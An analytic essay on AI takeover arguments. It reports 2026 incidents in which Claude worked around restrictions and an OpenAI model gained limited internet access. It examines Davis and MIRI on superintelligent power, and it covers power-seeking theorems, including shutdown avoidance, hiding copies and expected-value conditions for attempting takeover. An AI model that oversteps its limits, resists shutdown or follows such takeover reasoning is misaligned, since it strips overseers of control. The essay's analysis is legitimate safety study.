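Repair has kept up with discovery in some places but not others. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, so a rich company can go much faster when it has to. But VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found, and *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that maintainers had marked 217 as fixed, or about 4%, while 4,866 more had been reported to them and were still waiting. Some of those reports were probably recent, but many programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand each fault, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else, and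 then every user has to install it.

On these figures, attackers gained more than defenders in 2026, though not by enough to overwhelm anyone. The flaws AI finds already exist, and fixing one removes it for good, so defenders will have the advantage in the long run if they can fix the backlog faster than attackers exploit it. Counts of flaws also don't measure damage, since one fault in a power company's controls may matter more than a thousand in old games.

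Defenders did better in cryptography, because the AI companies looked for weaknesses before anyone else and reported them. HAWK failed before anyone relied on it. A more serious case became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

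No result of 2026 comes closer to turning thought directly into power. Someone who secretly held a practical attack on widely used cryptography might read private messages or pass off malicious software as genuine. The companies found the weaknesses in months at most, but replacing the affected systems worldwide will take much longer. Anyone who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them later.

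The replacements are also under attack, though with much less success so far. Several of the new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic also found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that, for the standards in use, this attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far beyond reach. The group advises everyone to keep moving to the new standards, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that can switch schemes quickly.

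In all these cases, people had asked the models to look for weaknesses, and the models reported what they found. The danger in a takeover scenario is a model that finds such a weakness during other work and conceals it. Nobody has reported such a case, but people wouldn't know about one if the model hid the weakness successfully.

### Whether anyone noticed

The fifth step requires opposition to fail, and in 2026 developers gained some experience in dealing with AI systems that acted in unintended ways. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the effects minimal, but one incident went undiscovered for two months. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after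 one of them gained limited access to the internet.

People noticed the incidents, and a leading company paused for eleven days. In AI 2027, the fictional committee votes to continue despite much worse signs because it fears losing to China. The real decision was easier, since such a short pause does a company little harm. The incidents are also weak evidence about an AI that is trying to hide. These models used forbidden means to finish tasks and had no long-term plan to conceal, and the record can include only what somebody eventually found.

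A two-month delay in noticing would probably still leave time to catch an AI that has to build robots and factories, but an AI that needs only a stolen key and somewhere to copy itself could be out of reach within a day.

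## Whether omnipotence is a coherent end point or goal

An AI that copied itself onto stolen servers would still have to deal with everyone who wanted to stop it. Takeover arguments usually assume that it would win anyway, and critics often complain that this makes the AI practically omnipotent. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom puts "essentially no limit" on what a superintelligence could do. In Davis's reading, Bostrom's superintelligence quickly becomes far better than anyone before it at inventing technology and manipulating people, and it easily outwits eight billion people who do not want to be exterminated.

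Davis thinks the assumption is clearest where Bostrom says that, if all goes well, a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes and end wars. But deflecting an asteroid doesn't take omnipotence, since NASA changed the orbit of a small one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Ending all wars is a better example, because it would require control over every army on Earth.

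### The elephant and the mouse

Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over us to a man's over a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. An elephant's brain is roughly ten thousand times as heavy as a mouse's and over three times as heavy as ours, yet elephants don't rule mice. Davis adds that most of the growth in brain size happened before humans appeared and brought no spectacular power.

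MIRI replied that Bostrom never claims an AI would be omnipotent. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is plenty we can't do, and an AI would need only a similar advantage over us. MIRI also expects the gap to be much larger than the one between elephants and mice, since transistors already switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire. A scientist who thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

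The gap between the elephant's brain and the mouse's is already enormous, so the size of the gap doesn't answer Davis. MIRI's better point is that its scientist starts with abilities that elephants lack. Human scientists can transform the world in 115 years, but we don't know how much of that they could have done by thinking alone.

### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Davis answers that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slower machine could do the same things if you waited. But in a contest, the slower side may not be able to wait. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* describes a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast, and predicts that the company would take over the world unless a rival got the potion too. The company would probably become very rich, but its suppliers and customers would still work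 at the usual speed, so the company as a whole wouldn't go ten times as fast.

An AI that thought a million times faster than people would spend nearly all of a research project waiting for experiments. If a project takes people nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, the AI would finish the thinking in under five minutes, but the project would still take a year. If the thinking and the experiments each took people five years, the project would take the AI five years.

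MIRI's claim that advances worth tens of thousands of years "can be ours by Tuesday" is therefore plausible only for work that needs no waiting, such as mathematics. MIRI partly concedes this in a note. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, building it may take longer than the thinking, and the AI would then be easier to monitor and regulate. The same goes for takeover plans that need new factories or laboratory trials.

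MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and says this person could conceivably come to dominate the world. The traveller is much better off than Kruel's hundred experts in ancient Rome. An AI is more like the experts, since it can't bring factories from the future.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes the same problem from the AI's side. If an agent speeds up and its surroundings don't, the world seems to the agent to slow down. At a million times human speed, waiting ten seconds for a person's answer would feel like waiting nearly four months. The agent could think harder about each observation and should make better decisions, but Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with little information. An AI with enough laboratories could gather more by running thousands of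 experiments at once.

### Three meanings of omnipotence

Davis and MIRI partly disagree because people can mean at least three things by omnipotence.

| Meaning | Could an AI have it? | Does a takeover require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to do anything at all | No | No |
| Power to do anything that physics allows | Perhaps approximately, after a long time | No |
| More power than all opponents together | Possibly | It would be enough, but less might do |

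The first meaning leads to the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it can, there could be a stone it can't lift. If it can't, there is a stone it can't make, so either way there is something it can't do.

The usual answer to the paradox, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. A stone too heavy for a being that can lift any stone is a contradiction, like a round square, so being unable to make one is no weakness. Descartes thought that God could do even the logically impossible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that this also resolves the paradox, since a being that can do one impossible thing, making the stone, can do another and lift it. On a third view, the being can make the stone but stops being omnipotent when it does.

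The first repair is too weak if it defines omnipotence as only the power to do whatever is possible *for that being*. As the philosopher Alvin Plantinga pointed out, someone whose nature allowed him to do nothing except scratch his ear would then be omnipotent.

The paradox of omnipotence matters little for AI, because it arises only for a being without limits. A boatbuilder can make a boat too heavy for them to lift without contradiction, and an AI could likewise build a successor that it couldn't control, though this might be a serious mistake.

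A takeover requires at most the third kind of power, and may require less because potential opponents don't always unite. Cortés would have lost to the peoples of Mexico if they had united, but many of them fought on his side. Proving that no machine can break the laws of logic or physics therefore doesn't refute the argument.

But people who defend takeover arguments sometimes rely on a stronger kind of power than they admit. They come close to assuming it when they say of every obstacle that the AI would be clever enough to get past it. MIRI is right that Bostrom doesn't claim the AI would be omnipotent, but as Davis correctly points out, little in the later stages of Bostrom's scenario seems difficult for it.

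According to the reply to Davis on the Effective Altruism Forum, he doesn't explain why a superintelligence couldn't be so powerful. One possible reason, also given in the reply, is that no government or company has ever managed to take over the world, so there may be a limit to how much power one system can gain. Bostrom's explanation is that large organizations suffer from bureaucracy and from members with their own aims, whereas the parts of an AI might all have the same goal. This would remove one obstacle to growth, but an AI would still have rivals, as large organizations do.

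### Physical and computational limits

A superintelligence would also fall short of the second kind of power, at least for a long time. Genewein and colleagues call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list several limits. Experiments on living things, economies and societies must run in real time unless somebody can simulate them accurately enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make with a finite supply of energy.

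No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to get halfway round the Earth. To minds that run a million times as fast as ours, that delay would feel like about 18 hours. A group of such fast AI systems spread around the world would wait a long time for one another's replies, so they would have to either act separately or do most of their thinking in one place, which would make them easier to find.

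Computation has limits too. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Many other problems are solvable in principle but would take far too long in the worst case. These limits are less of an obstacle than they sound, because they concern the hardest cases and an approximate answer is often good enough. They also apply to the AI's opponents, so they do little to prevent a takeover.

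Limits on observation can matter more. Suppose somebody is forecasting a system in which every error doubles in two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would make the first error a thousand times smaller, but it would grow back to its old size in about ten doublings:

extra time = 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring a million times more accurately would extend a forecast by only 40 days. Even with very expensive sensors, the AI could still be unable to forecast the next year. If politics or war behaves like this, a long secret plan would need constant revision, however clever the planner was. But nobody knows how quickly errors double in politics, and an AI that can react quickly doesn't have to predict so far ahead.

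Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't tell from their limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing. The limits rule some things out, but a huge range of things that people can't yet do may still be possible.

Even the best possible intelligence has limits. Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, defines intelligence as average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to learn by observing and acting. It has the best average, but a specialist may beat it at a particular task.

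An upper limit on an intelligence score doesn't rule out enormous differences in power. Hutter uses chess to show that whether intelligence has an upper limit can depend on the scale. If perfect play has an intelligence *I* of 1, a program can approach 1 but never pass it. If we measure 1/(1 − *I*) instead, programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 score 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect one scores infinity, although none of them plays any better than before. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, but he suggests that among very intelligent agents, a tiny difference on it might decide which survive.

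### Chess without a queen

Chess also gives some idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, one of the best programs of the time, which started each game without one of its knights. Smerdon won 5–1, though Komodo would have been a heavy favourite against any human in an equal game.

Programs have since become much better at handicap games. An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will play almost perfectly, so when it starts a piece down, it calculates that every move loses and doesn't look for the moves most likely to confuse a person. Developers have trained versions of another program, Leela, for handicap games. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. They can start without a knight and beat grandmasters in fast games, or start without a queen and beat good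 amateurs.

This supports the fear that an AI could defeat a stronger side by exploiting its mistakes, and suggests that skill at ordinary contests may understate what an AI could do with special practice. But Leela does best in handicap games when its human opponents have little time to think, and it has had a great deal of practice, which an AI couldn't get at taking over the world. Some handicaps are also too large for any amount of skill to overcome, as when a chess player has only a king left and so can't checkmate.

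### Why an AI might want power

An AI could be capable of taking over without wanting to. The usual reason for expecting it to want power is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI can't make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so an AI with either goal has a reason to stay on. Money, computing power and information are also useful for most goals, so an AI could have a reason to seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

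Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, so that each step's reward is worth γ times as much as the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

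Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from there. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. The average is taken over all the goals the agent might have.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent is switched off, it stays in one state forever, and its power is ½, the average reward of a single state. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is ⅔. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra option adds power, but less than the one before. Going from 1 to 9 options raises power from 0.5 to 0.9, while going from 99 to 999 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.999.

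The theorems count the goals that favour each choice. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and that these outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove much more general versions of this. If one choice gives access to everything that another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and to something more, it is the better choice for most rearrangements of the rewards. In many environments, most goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

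The proofs assume that the agent always acts optimally in a finite world whose state it can observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, relaxes the assumption of optimality and covers many ways of making decisions that are not optimal. But the step from avoiding shutdown to harming people remains a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

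Gaining power doesn't always help an agent achieve its goal. Suppose an agent might have any of ten goals, and a detour to gain resources adds 100 points for one goal but subtracts 1 point for each of the others. The detour gains 9.1 points on average, so it increases the agent's power in roughly Turner's sense, but the agent would do better without it under nine of the ten goals. Turner and colleagues give an example of an environment where this happens.

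### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that it is much stronger than what people have defended. Power may be useful for most goals, but agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does pursue some power may not want that much.

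Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems. The first is that they don't show that an AI would have a catastrophic plan, even if they show that an AI with such a plan would resist shutdown. Nor does an AI need to get rid of people to keep its options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that getting rid of people might close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

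For the second objection, Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent might only count sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If there are 98 such states and two ordinary rooms, and rewards are random as before, the best state is in Dreamland 98% of the time. By the same counting argument, most agents should want to spend eternity there. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same. In the second case, we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

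This shows that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. A defender can reasonably reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that matter, while the states in Dreamland don't. But that assumes something about what the AI cares about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's third objection is that counting possible goals doesn't tell us which goals an AI will have. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values only the first. If we rearranged his values at random, he would value one of the three crimes most 75% of the time. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Training does the same for an AI.

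I. J. Good's successors would need evidence about training to answer this, and the power-seeking theorems don't provide any. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that this may be hard. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also complains that many arguments treat an AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

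To test this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and explained why this would be wrong, but its answer is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had the chance. Davis had likewise argued that an AI which understands human morality could easily follow it, and MIRI replied that you can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. In 2026 Claude, which can discuss ethics at length, still worked around restrictions when it should have stopped. Those were small offences, so they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

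### Power to do what

Some agents might want power for its own sake. Hutter expects this in a society of competing AI systems, because those that seek resources will tend to get more of them and spread, until most systems seek them. This could happen if AI systems copied themselves freely, but at present companies decide which models to copy. It also isn't obvious what an AI would be maximizing if its goal were simply power.

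Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's situation by all the ways the agent could set the probabilities of different outcomes. A situation that allows everything another does, and more, gives the agent more power and serves every goal at least as well. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer.

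His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first kind lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please likes nine of the outcomes equally and finds one worthless, while an agent that is hard to please likes only one.

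| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the other wants the power to bring about one rare success. Neither kind of power is simply greater, so the instruction "maximize power" is incomplete unless it specifies what the power is for, or at least how to compare different kinds. An agent that only tried to keep its options open would also have trouble using its power, since most actions close off some options.

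Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty. No other situation serves an agent's goal better, whatever that goal is. So omnipotence makes sense as the top of a scale of power, at least when the list of outcomes contains no contradictions, even though much of the scale below it is undefined. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be nearly as attractive.

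Someone can have absolute power over an outcome without having power over other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each give way if somebody suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has taken it from anyone. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and most people presumably wouldn't give way if an AI wanted to use the Earth for something else.

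### Limited goals and unlimited power

Tarsney expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting unless they can already expect a very good result without it, or the attempt would cost too much. Suppose an AI has a goal that it can either achieve completely or fail to achieve, such as making a million paperclips. It has a probability *p* of success if it leaves people in charge. If it tries to take over, it wins with probability *w* and then certainly achieves its goal, but if it loses, people switch it off and it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if:

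*w* > *p*

An AI with a modest goal has little reason to seek unlimited power unless it is already almost unbeatable. For example, if an ordinary factory gives the AI a 99.9% chance of making the paperclips it wants, it should try to take over only if it is more than 99.9% sure of winning.

Bostrom replies that an AI that has made exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it might use all the resources it can reach to keep checking. This could happen if the AI cares only about the paperclips and can take those resources at almost no risk. But if opponents have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it, trying to remove a one-in-a-million doubt is a bad bet. The AI in this example wants unlimited power because Bostrom assumes it can get that power very easily.

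The threat of shutdown gives the AI more reason to resist. If people have a 10% chance of switching it off before it finishes, *p* falls to 90%. But the AI could resist by hiding a copy of itself for a few weeks, which takes much less power than conquering the world. People could also reduce its incentive to resist by letting it finish harmless tasks.

A goal without an upper limit is far more dangerous. Suppose an AI values every additional paperclip equally, and expects to make a million under human control but 10^20 after a takeover. It should then attempt a takeover even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in 100 trillion. Such an AI wouldn't need to be anywhere near omnipotent to attempt one, though at those odds it would almost certainly fail. If it expected its chances to improve, it would do better to wait.
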